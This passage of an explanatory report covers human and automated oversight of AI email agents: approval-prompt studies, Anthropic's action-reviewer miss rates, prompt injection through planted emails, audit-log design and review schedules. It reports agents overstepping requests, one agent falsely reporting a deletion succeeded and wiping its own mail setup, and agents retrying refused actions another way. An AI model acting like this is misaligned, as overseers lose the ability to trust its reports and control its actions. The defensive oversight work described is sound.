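The test closest to email work is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned work, such as sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

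One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person to decide. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
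| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Person sets standing rules first | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 39.6% |

People who had to approve every action in Yan's study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 short, plain-language descriptions to judge, and supervising the agent was their only task. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency. The two studies also measured different things, since the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mostly milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's.

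The second group's results are harder to explain by fatigue. The model sent each person only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, and people still approved 46% of those seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and an action is no longer unauthorized once the person agrees to it. But the result shows that even when a model picks out the right actions for review, people may still approve them with little scrutiny.

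Standing rules did not help, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. Of the 35 people in the standing-rules group, 17 approved at least one action that they had said before the task the agent should never take. Yan can't say whether they reconsidered once they saw the details or just went along with the agent.

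The study was a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. It therefore can't show how people would respond after months of prompts from an agent in their own mailbox.

### How the automated reviewer works, and what it misses

Anthropic described its reviewer in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking. The classifier then reasons more slowly about any action it flagged, and may let it through.

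The classifier receives what the user wrote and the action the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, so that instructions planted in them can't reach the classifier. This partly addresses the concern in AWS's guidance about using a model as the gatekeeper. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the person.

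In tests for the engineering post, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped while trying to be helpful. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an email user who says "clean up my inbox" has not specified which actions the agent may take.

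Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The August post includes no new figure for the 52 real cases.

That post also reports a prompt-injection test by another outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with the reviewer. This is weaker evidence that the reviewer works than it seems, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even when the reviewer and all approval prompts were switched off.

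Such a reviewer would face different problems with email. A programming agent seldom needs to send data outside its project, so the reviewer can treat that as suspicious, but an email agent routinely sends information to other people. If the reviewer in the Claude apps also can't see what the agent has read, it can't check the agent's actions against the mailbox. When the account manager asks her agent to move Thursday's client meeting, the reviewer would see her request and which meeting the agent chose, but not that the calendar has two meetings with that client.

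### Who decides when the reviewer replaces the person?

A person who approves each action also decides what happens in her name. If an automated reviewer takes over, even one with a better catch rate, she gives up that decision to a system that follows rules written mostly by its maker. She may have reasons to hold a message that no default rule covers, such as an ongoing dispute between her firm and the client. When the same company supplies the agent and the reviewer, it largely determines both what the agent tries to do and what stops it.

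Someone who approves nearly every action without reading the request loses little control if an automated reviewer takes over. If the reviewer blocks a mass deletion she didn't want, it serves her better than a prompt she would have accepted. She also keeps some say over its decisions, because Anthropic lets users and administrators add rules, including bans the reviewer may never override.

Asking people whether they feel in control isn't enough to establish whether they are. Yan's participants gave similarly high ratings for control under all three designs, although one design blocked much less than the other two.

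The evidence supports the reply for destructive actions, where the reviewer clearly outperformed people in Anthropic's experiment. It is much weaker for messages that commit someone to something, because whether to send them depends on what that person wants. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it acknowledges in the engineering post that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. According to press accounts, Duet also still requests approval before sending a message.

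### When a person's involvement improves the result

If people can't usefully check everything, it matters where they step in. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that handled six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each step, do both, or do neither.

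Editing helped when the plan had a flaw that people could fix. On the currency exchange task, the assistant had put two transactions into one step, so it always missed one of them. None of the people who had to accept the plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But editing made good plans worse. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

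Checking the steps helped most on the trip task. The plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of people who could correct individual steps got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of the others. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, although involvement during execution made a statistically significant difference only on the trip task.

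Being involved did not make people better at judging when to trust the assistant. The three flawed plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required, and at most 21% of people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted any of the three. Being involved also took more effort and left people less confident.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models in current products, so its error rates are out of date. Flaws in a well-written plan may now be harder to spot, because newer models write more convincing plans.

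### Designs that follow from the evidence

**A person can approve a whole plan and then hold the agent to it.** For the rescheduled meeting, one plan could have shown which of the two client meetings would move, the new time in both time zones, the note to the client, and the budget meeting that the agent wanted to decline. The account manager would have had a chance to catch all three of the agent's mistakes in a single prompt. Anthropic's figures suggest that people engage more with plans than with single actions.

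Approving a plan isn't enough to keep a person in control. In He and colleagues' study, about a third of tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result. The software should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again if the agent adds a recipient or changes a meeting that isn't in the plan.

An approval prompt should show each recipient's full address, mark anyone the user has never written to, and show a meeting's old and new times side by side. These facts should come from the mail and calendar systems, since the agent's description may be wrong. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether the user can undo the action, and how.

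An agent can group routine items for approval, for example by listing forty newsletters to archive together. The user then answers one prompt instead of forty but can more easily miss a client email misfiled among them, so grouping suits only actions that the user can reverse.

Designers should also be careful about letting software turn repeated approvals into permanent permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep clicking "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and ask the user to confirm a rule for that recipient alone. AWS advises limiting each standing permission to a specific operation and never approving a whole class of actions without limits.

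The software can hold an outgoing message for several minutes and show a cancel button, so the user can stop it but doesn't have to answer a prompt. Yan proposes a countdown like this for reversible actions, and the delay makes an email briefly reversible. But it doesn't help a user who is away from her screen, so a message to a new client or a large group would still need a prompt that waits for an answer.

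Users are much more likely to read approval prompts properly when they see only a few. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them is dangerous. If every action triggers a prompt, the user has to find one bad request among 1,000. If a reviewer with the error rates in Anthropic's engineering post passed her only the actions it blocked, she would see about five prompts, usually including the dangerous one.

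The software needs to select which actions require the user's approval, because users may not keep the risky ones for themselves. An experiment with 73 students in *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that they avoided handing deletions to an assistant.

Yan's second group shows the limit of this approach. Seven of its ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, and people still approved nearly half of those. Each prompt included a description of the action but no notice that it went beyond the request. A line such as "you did not ask for this" might help, but Yan didn't test one.

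Nobody has yet shown that these designs work in real mailboxes. An employer could use Anthropic's method to test its own design, occasionally showing staff a harmless test prompt with an obviously wrong recipient. If most people approve it, the prompts aren't giving them much control.

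## What must an audit trail record to be useful?

If people approve only the riskiest actions, nobody sees most of an agent's work before it happens. To find out later why a meeting moved or who received an email, they have to look in the audit trail. An ordinary mail log might show only that an account sent a message at 14:32. That was usually enough when one person used each account, but it doesn't show why an agent sent the message or who allowed it.

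### What a reviewer needs to know

If a colleague complains that a meeting moved without warning, the reviewer needs a record of the exact operation, including the old time, the new time and everyone the agent notified. The entry "Updated calendar" would be too vague to help. The trail should record the result returned by the calendar service, because agents sometimes report success when an action has failed, as Ash did with the email it claimed to have deleted.

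The reviewer also needs to know which version of the agent was running. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its standing instructions and its tools, and its maker can change any of these at any time. Without version numbers, a reviewer could test today's agent, fail to reproduce last month's mistake and wrongly conclude that it was a fluke.

Each log entry should identify the person whose request the agent was carrying out and the text that prompted the action, because the text may come from someone else. In a prompt injection attack, a user might ask for a summary of her inbox, and a stranger's email might then cause the agent to forward a file. If the log contains only her request, the forwarding looks like part of a task she set. The log should therefore also list the messages, files and invitations the agent read before it acted.

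The log should also record why the software allowed the action, whether because of a standing rule, an automated reviewer's decision or a person's click. If a person approved it, the log should include a copy of the approval prompt, since she can only have approved what it showed her. Her response time is also useful, because if she accepted a long email after one second, she probably didn't read it.

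Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend similar fields, plus the chain of delegation (which agent passed work to which). In Shane Mac's case, that field could have shown whether his finance agent handed the summary to the agent that posted it. Surapani and colleagues also point out that a digital signature can prove whose key approved an action, but not that the person understood what the action would do.

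Finally, the reviewer needs to know whether anyone can still undo the action, how, and until when. For a deleted email, the entry should show when the service will empty the trash.

### One complete entry

In this invented example, the account manager asks her agent to move an internal budget review with four colleagues. The calendar tool moves the event and emails all four in one operation.

```
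Entry            4417 (run 2291, step 6)
Time             8 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC
Agent            scheduler-12, release 3.4, instructions v9, model build 2026-11
Account used     scheduler-12@example.com, with edit rights to principal's calendar
Principal        account.manager@example.com
Trigger          Typed request 8841: "Move Thursday's budget review to next week"
Text read        Calendars of 5 people, 10-18 December
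                 Email thread 7730 (4 messages, all from colleagues)
Action           calendar.move_event, notify attendees = yes
Event            5120, Budget review
Old time         Thursday 10 December, 15:00-16:00 UTC
New time         Tuesday 15 December, 10:00-11:00 UTC
Email recipients dana@example.com, lee@example.com,
                 priya@example.com, tom@example.com
Email text       "The budget review has moved to Tuesday 15 December, 10:00 UTC."
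Rule             R7, version 2: ask before notifying other people
Decision         Held for approval, then allowed
Approver         account.manager@example.com, 14:32:05, 19 seconds after prompt
Prompt copy      P-5530
Result           Event moved; mail server accepted 4 of 4 emails
Undo             Event: move back. Emails: no recall, send a correction
Agent's reason   "First slot when all five are free" (unverified)
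Previous hash    9c41...e07a
Entry hash       5f2b...d318
```

The two hashes at the end help a reviewer detect later changes to the log. The example combines the request and the result in one entry, but in practice the software should record the request before it releases the action and add the result in a second entry. If it wrote nothing until the end, a crash after the action but before the log entry could leave four colleagues with a new meeting time and no record of how it was changed.

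A yes-or-no approval field can lose information. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, give sample records from an illustrative customer-service email agent. After the agent wrote an email, the software asked the person who started the task for approval, and that person replied with an instruction to change the event date to October 31. A reviewer needs the wording of that instruction to check whether the final email followed it.

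### Blocked, refused and ignored

The log should also record actions that were blocked or refused. One blocked attempt to forward a file may mean little, but six attempts in an hour to send it to the same unfamiliar address suggest that someone has hijacked the agent. After a user refuses an action, the agent may try another route to the same result, as one of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' study suspected. A reviewer can spot this only if the refusal and the later action appear in the same record.

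Microsoft's data loss prevention service, which checks outgoing material for sensitive content, can block an agent's email. Microsoft warns that the agent does not detect the block, so the agent's owner has to monitor the policy and work out how it affects the agent's later steps. The agent could, for example, tell the person it works for that a blocked contract had been sent, then schedule a call to discuss it.

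The log must also record approval prompts that nobody answered in time and requests the agent refused. If Ash's log had included the impostor's instructions that Ash refused in one channel, Ash's principal might have been ready when the impostor tried again in another.

Emails the agent ignores are easy to leave out of an audit trail, because ignoring an email involves no tool call beyond reading it. The software could require the agent to give each message a short label, such as "newsletter, archived" or "no reply needed". Someone looking for a client's unanswered question could then search the messages labeled "no reply needed" instead of the whole inbox.

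### Telling the agent from the user

If an agent shares the user's account, the user can't use the mail log to show that she didn't write a message, and her employer can't use it to challenge her if she blames the agent for a message she did write.

Surapani and colleagues use the term *attribution gap* for a related problem, in which an action comes from a valid account and passes every technical check, but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity software company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The test is demanding, since a firm that could trace actions in email but not in its databases would fail, but 28% is still low for something that most investigations would depend on.

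Giving the agent a separate identity fixes part of this. Microsoft says the agentType property in the logs of Entra, its directory, shows whether an agent was involved in an event. In November, it said agents from outside platforms, including OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, would also get their own Entra identities, with the rollout finishing in December.

The log must connect the agent to a person. Microsoft's *Observability integration for Copilot Studio* includes a sample event with the name and ID of the agent and the name and email address of the person who called it. This works well when someone types a request. When a timer starts the agent, nobody is calling it, so the log should identify whoever set the timer. When an incoming email starts it, the log should list the sender separately from the person who authorised the agent to respond to such emails, so that readers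 don't mistake a stranger for the person the agent acts for.

The log should also store account IDs. With display names alone, it would have attributed the impostor's instructions to Ash's principal.

### What Microsoft and Google log today

Microsoft keeps several overlapping records. Purview, its compliance service, records interactions with Copilot and other AI applications. Agent 365, its agent management service, receives more detailed records from the agents. The table compares what a reviewer needs to know with the fields Microsoft documented for Purview's Copilot records in February 2026 and for Agent 365 in June.

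| Question | Copilot record in Purview | Agent 365 record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The file or email, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it | The tool, the values passed to it and the result |
| Which agent and version? | Agent ID, name and version | Agent ID and name, and the model, but no agent version |
| On whose authority? | The user in the interaction | The ID of the person who called the agent |
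| In response to what? | ID numbers of the prompt and response, and a list of files and emails used | The text of the messages |
| Under which rule? | Only policies that blocked or restricted access | No field |
| Who approved it? | Not among the common fields | No field |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not among the common fields | No field |

The most important detail missing from Agent 365's records is who approved an action. If the agent moved the budget review, an administrator could see in Agent 365 that it had used the calendar tool and who had called the agent, but not whether the account manager had approved the move. An organisation could fill this gap by having its approval software log each approver's decision with the conversation ID that Agent 365 already uses to link the steps of a run.

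Some of what Agent 365 collects is also hard to search. As of June, advanced hunting, the query system in Microsoft Defender, did not include the values passed to a tool. A security analyst could search for every time an agent used its send tool, but would have to go elsewhere to find every email it sent to a particular address.

Teams has a more readable view, an Activity tab that groups an agent's actions into sessions. All the agent's interactions in one Outlook thread count as a single session, which helps someone follow a negotiation with a client. Microsoft says only the agent's manager can see the tab.

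Reviewers may also need to know what an administrator had allowed when an agent acted. Microsoft began logging administrators' changes to Copilot agents in late 2025 (*MC1169075*, 2025). Asböck (2026) tested the feature in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*. The log recorded that he had blocked agents and switched off third-party ones, but it had no entries for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or for SharePoint agents, even when an administrator had blocked them.

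Google Workspace administrators can check a log of outside apps that access users' data through Google's APIs. The log identifies both the app and the user, so administrators can distinguish the actions of an agent that connects this way from the user's own. But Google can't log an approval that the user gave inside another company's app. And if an agent operates the mailbox through the user's signed-in browser, its actions look like the user's.

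### How to detect changes to the log

An intruder who hijacks an agent has reason to alter the log afterwards, and a *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. For a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

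In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

`hash(n) = H(hash(n−1), entry(n))`

Suppose a toy hash chain has three entries, the numbers 12, 45 and 7. Each hash is ten times the previous hash, plus the entry, reduced to its remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from zero, the hashes are 12, 68 and 8. If someone changes 45 to 46, the second hash becomes 69 and the third becomes 18, so the stored values no longer match. Deleting or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

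An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The intruder can also delete the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To make this tampering detectable, the software should regularly copy the latest hash to a system the intruder can't reach. With hourly copies, the intruder can alter at most about an hour of entries without detection.

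A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false or incomplete when it was written. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that in 2025 some Microsoft 365 Copilot audit records left out details of SharePoint files that Copilot had used, and that Microsoft later fixed the problem. Checking a hash chain of those records would not have exposed the missing details.

The agent must not be able to write to its own log. If it could, planted text in an email might cause it to record a forwarded file as a routine archive. An agent can also destroy evidence without an attacker's involvement, as the agent Ash did when it wiped its own mail setup. The software that carries out the agent's requests should write the entries, using an account the agent can't access. Surapani and colleagues report that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US government's standards institute, has called for logs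 that agents can't tamper with.

Agent 365 meets this only in part. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts*, the agent's own code, not the language model, sends the records. The server checks that the agent ID matches the account sending the data, so one agent can't file entries under another's name. But this check can't establish that an entry is true or that the agent sent one for every action. Microsoft's labels also show whether a tool call entry came from the software kit, a gateway or a tool server. Entries from a gateway or tool server are better evidence because they don't rely on the agent's code.

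Entries can also go missing without tampering. If nobody in the organisation holds a suitable licence, Agent 365 accepts the data, returns a success code and discards the data. Microsoft tells developers that a success code "is not proof of ingestion" and that they should verify their first runs. An employer could check by having the agent send a harmless test email and then looking for the entry.

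Comparing the audit trail with the mail server's count of sent messages is a good ongoing check for missing entries. If the server recorded twelve messages from the agent's account on Monday and the audit trail has eleven, one is missing. The comparison is much harder when the agent shares the user's account, because the server's count also includes messages the user wrote.

### Should the log include the agent's reasons?

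Agent 365 has an optional field for the agent's "thought process", the text in which a model works through a task before acting. This text may leave out what actually caused the action, so reviewers can't rely on it to learn why the agent acted, which is what they most want to know.

A reviewer who finds no mention of a suspicious email in an agent's written reasoning shouldn't conclude that the email had no effect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and when a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These were early 2025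 models answering test questions, so the percentages may not apply to current agents working on email.

Explanations that an agent gives afterwards are weaker still because, like the confession Yue received, they may only echo the question.

The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping. They can give an investigator a lead, for instance if the agent wrote that it was following instructions from an invitation. They are most useful when they contain something a person can check. In Cheng and colleagues' sample records, a model decided that it was time to request approval because the log showed an email generated at 08:24:37, an event anyone can look up. "First slot when all five are free" is as easy to check against the calendars, but "this seemed best for the client" is harder to check.

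The log should therefore label the agent's stated reasons as unverified and keep them separate from the facts that the software recorded. It would also make sense to show the reasons last, because they could sway a human reviewer. Anthropic hid such reasons from its automated reviewer to avoid the same risk.

To find out what caused an action, an investigator can rerun the task several times in a test environment, with and without the suspicious email. If the agent forwards the file in nine of ten runs with the email and in none without it, the email very probably caused the forwarding. A single rerun would prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Reruns require a copy of everything the agent read, which creates a privacy problem.

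### Other people's messages in the log

A complete log of an email agent's activity duplicates much of the mailbox. It can include a colleague's message about her illness or a client's complaint about his boss, though neither sender agreed to have an agent read their email. People without access to the mailbox may be able to read the log. Surapani and colleagues warn that such logs are also valuable targets for attackers.

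**Storing the full text** of what the agent read gives investigators the most evidence, because they can see it even if someone has since deleted the original. But any planted instructions remain in the stored text, so a model that later helps review the log could follow them too.

**Storing references** keeps the log small and leaves the messages where they were. Purview's Copilot records, for example, refer to prompts and responses whose text is stored in the user's mailbox. Microsoft says a separate tool tries to retrieve the chat text when a reviewer looks at an event. But a reference is useless once the original is gone, and an agent that deletes email by mistake can destroy the evidence of its error. An outsider can also edit a linked document after the agent has read it, as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* did with his server rules.

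If an audit trail stores a hash of the original text alongside a reference to the document, an investigator can tell whether the document has changed, though she can't recover the earlier version. An attacker could work out a short text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility, so the software should include a secret key in the calculation.

**Storing redacted text** removes details such as account numbers and keeps the rest. Microsoft does this with the user messages that Copilot Studio agents log, according to the Chinese edition of its guide, *Copilot Studio的可观测性集成*. But redaction can remove details a reviewer needs. If the agent sent a contract to the wrong Dana, a reviewer can't tell from a log that hides email addresses.

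Developers can also leave the text out altogether. According to Microsoft, Agent 365's software kit has a setting, off by default, that keeps the messages people send to an agent out of its main activity record. Turning it on protects the privacy of staff requests, but the organisation then needs another copy of them to check whether the agent did more than someone asked.

A mixture seems better than any single method. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. For email, that could mean storing the full text of whatever the agent sent or deleted, along with the messages that led to it, and only references and hashes for everything else. If an agent reads 200 messages a day and answers ten of them, a full log would copy 210 messages, while the mixed log would copy about 20 if each reply depended on one message. The drawback is that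 if a message that looked harmless turns out to matter, the log may contain only its hash.

Organisations may also want to delete message text sooner than the rest of an entry, subject to any legal retention period. Deleting text from a simple hash chain would break it, but the software can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chained entry. Someone can then delete the colleague's message about her illness, and the record of what the agent did with it remains verifiable.

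Access to the log needs its own record. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) explains that Microsoft is introducing audit events for the permission checks made when people use the Purview portal. These events could help an employer investigate an administrator who had been browsing colleagues' correspondence without a reason. Ordinary employees usually have no access to Purview, so to check her own agent each evening, the account manager needs a view limited to what it did for her.

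## How often should the record be reviewed, and how much of it?

Reviewers need to check the record at several different intervals, because each catches failures that the others miss. If the account manager reads her agent's record every evening, she finds the declined budget meeting the same day. But an evening check is too late to stop a mass deletion at noon, and it won't show her that the agent can still open the files of a client she stopped working with in spring.

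### Four rhythms

Immediate alerts work only for events that software can detect with a rule, such as fifty deletions in a minute, a new forwarding address, or repeated attempts to send a blocked file. An alert can reach an administrator while there is still time to stop the agent. But a polite note with the wrong meeting time wouldn't trigger one, because it doesn't break any such rule.

A daily digest shows the user what the agent sent, moved, declined, deleted and chose to ignore. Only the user knows what she meant by a request such as "move the Thursday meeting", so she can spot mistakes that would look fine to anyone else. The software should build the digest from the audit trail, not from the agent's own summary. If the digest covers 40 messages a day, though, she will probably skim it.

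In a weekly sample, someone reads a few log entries in full, including the emails that led to each action. This can reveal habits that don't stand out in a single message, such as telling clients too much about internal deadlines. It also lets a second person look at messages the user approved without reading, though most of the week's messages still go unread.

In a quarterly review of access rights, the administrator compares the agent's connectors, permissions and standing approvals with those the log shows it using, and removes any it doesn't use. This can catch an old "Always allow" rule, or an agent whose user has left the firm, before either causes a failure. The administrator doesn't read any correspondence, so the review doesn't assess the quality of the agent's messages.

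### What existing standards ask for

Security standards already set intervals for reviewing computer logs. The strictest of the three compared here is PCI DSS, which covers organisations that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1 requires them to review security events at least once a day, along with the logs of systems that store or process card data, other critical systems, and systems with security functions, according to an unofficial copy, WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily*. For all other logs, the organisation sets the interval through its own risk analysis, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?*

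Version 8.1.2 of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security, recommends that organisations review audit logs at least weekly. It also recommends checking at least quarterly that all active accounts, including the service accounts that software uses, are authorised, and reviewing access privileges at least once a year.

AU-6 is the log-review control in SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST. Under the control's current text, which appears in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, each organisation chooses how often to review its logs and adjusts the level of review when credible information points to a change in risk.

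These norms were not written for AI agents. CIS wants reviewers to look for abnormal events that could indicate a threat. An agent that moves the wrong meeting uses a valid account, in office hours, for a task it does every day, so a reviewer looking for intruders would probably miss the mistake. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (April 2026) acknowledges that organisations have to interpret the Controls before applying them to agents.

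Reviewing the log on schedule also doesn't show that anyone read it carefully. The scoring method in the Controls Assessment Specification's *8.11* uses only the dates of two consecutive log reviews, and an organisation fails if they are more than seven days apart. An organisation would pass if someone opened the log for a minute every Friday. CIS warns that many enterprises keep logs for compliance but rarely analyse them, so attackers sometimes control machines for months or years.

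Software made for agents may not review logs automatically. Microsoft's self-assessment, *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance*, rates the company's governance toolkit as only partly covering log review. The toolkit can search the log and feed dashboards, but it has "no automated review".

Daily and weekly reviews are still a sensible starting point for agents. CIS asks organisations to keep logs for at least 90 days, but a quarter can last 92, so the oldest entries may be gone before the administrator does a quarterly review.

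### What a random sample can find

Suppose an agent sends 200 messages a week, two of them bad, and a reviewer reads 20 at random. The chance that both bad messages are among the 180 she doesn't read is

`180/200 × 179/199 ≈ 0.81`

so she has about a 19% chance of reading at least one. If the agent sends two bad messages every week, her chance over four weeks is

`1 − 0.81⁴ ≈ 0.57`

or 57%. At that pace she would need about 14 weeks for a 95% chance. To reach 95% in a single week, she would have to read 155 of the 200 messages.

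She may also read a bad message without noticing anything wrong. If she recognises only half of the bad messages she reads, her weekly chance of catching one falls to about 10%, and her four-week chance to 34%. She would have to read 40 messages a week to do as well as someone who reads 20 and recognises every problem.

A sample this small is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If one message in ten is bad, she has an 89% chance of reading at least one bad message in a week. But if she finds none in a month, she has still read only 80 messages, too few to justify a promotion by themselves.

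### How long a fault can run

A systematic fault keeps doing damage until someone finds it. If an agent sends 40 messages a day, a wrong phone number in its signature can reach 200 people before a weekly review, or 40 before a daily one. Those are the worst cases, and a fault that starts at a random point between reviews affects about half as many messages on average.

Both figures assume that the first review finds the fault. If the fault affects only one message in 20, such as those to clients in another time zone, a weekly sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including an example. The fault therefore has about a one-in-three chance of continuing into a second week, even if the reviewer would recognise it on sight.

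The reviewer can reduce the exposure by reading four messages a day instead of 20 on Friday. This takes the same time and gives her about the same chance of reading one of two bad messages in a week, but she would see the wrong phone number after at most 40 messages.

The interval between reviews should also be shorter than the time available to fix a mistake. If a mail service empties its trash after 30 days, a quarterly review will come too late to recover most deleted emails. Mistakes in a calendar entry need to be found before the event takes place.

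### Reading the risky messages first

Random sampling is as likely to pick a note to a colleague as a contract sent to a stranger, so the reviewer can do better by choosing more of the actions that could cause serious harm. Messages to new recipients are worth checking because the agent may have the wrong person or be following an attacker's instructions. Attachments can disclose far more than the message itself, and deletions and external invitations can be hard to undo.

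Suppose 30 of the week's 200 messages go to a new recipient or carry an attachment. The reviewer still reads 20 messages, but she picks 15 at random from those 30 and five from the other 170. Her chance of reading at least one of the two bad messages now depends on which group each one is in.

| Where the two bad messages are | 20 at random | 15 risky and 5 others |
|---|---|---|
| Both among the 30 risky messages | 19% | 76% |
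| One in each group | 19% | 51% |
| Both among the 170 others | 19% | 6% |

The bottom row shows why it is useful to keep choosing some messages at random. An agent's mistakes aren't necessarily concentrated in the messages with the highest stakes. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped about as often when the extra action would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't. Reading the risky messages first is still worthwhile, because a mistake there does more harm.

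The reviewer can't read the agent's overall error rate directly from such a sample. If one of the 20 messages is bad, the error rate in the sample is 5%. If that message was among the 15 risky ones, however, it suggests about two bad messages in the whole risky group of 30, which is 1% of the week's mail if the rest is clean. The other five messages in the sample are too few to establish that the rest is clean.

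When a risky group is small, the reviewer can read all of it instead of a sample. If the agent wrote to eight new people this week, for example, she can read all eight messages.

### Events that should trigger a review

Some events call for an immediate, unscheduled review. According to NIST's discussion of AU-6, in the copy published by Open Security Architecture, organisations may change the frequency, scope or depth of review when they receive new information.

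A model update is one such event. CIS warns that the behaviour of AI systems shifts with every update, so last month's clean record may not reflect how the agent behaves now. The reviewer could read all 40 messages from the first day after the update and compare them with those from a day in the week before.

A new connector gives the agent new ways to combine and leak information, as happened with Mac's bank balances. When someone adds one, the administrator should list everything the agent can now read and everywhere it can send that information.

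After a complaint, the reviewer should also search for similar messages, going back to the last date on which she knows the agent handled them correctly. If one client received the wrong time because of a time-zone fault, other clients in that zone probably did too.

Unusual message volume can expose a runaway exchange between two agents. To detect it, the software needs a baseline of normal volume, which guidance reproduced by WithPCI calls critical to automated log review. If an agent usually sends 40 messages a day, 90 by noon is worth checking. A day with only three is also worth checking, because the agent may have stopped answering people.

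This kind of trigger can miss slow changes. If the software compares each week only with the one before, an agent whose output grows by 10% a week will more than double it in eight weeks without ever looking unusual. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists subtle degradation over time among what agent monitoring has to detect. It helps to compare each week with a fixed baseline, such as the month after the last thorough review.

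### Why reviewers miss what they read

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when nothing else about the task changes. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer has raised miss rates in experiments from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Bad messages make up the same 1% share in the example above. Radiologists and professional airport screeners show the effect too.

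The main reason, according to Caruso and colleagues, is that people start to demand more evidence before they call something a target. They may also stop searching sooner. A reviewer who has read sixty harmless emails may assume that an odd recipient is harmless too.

These experiments used images, and judging an email is a different task. Some found the effect only when participants were told after each answer whether they had been right. Log reviewers seldom get that feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker.

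*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied programmers in a situation closer to reviewing an agent's finished work. The 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

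For email, the review software could reveal some errors that reviewers would otherwise find only if they already suspected them. It could compare the time in a note with the time in the calendar, allow for the client's time zone, and highlight any mismatch.

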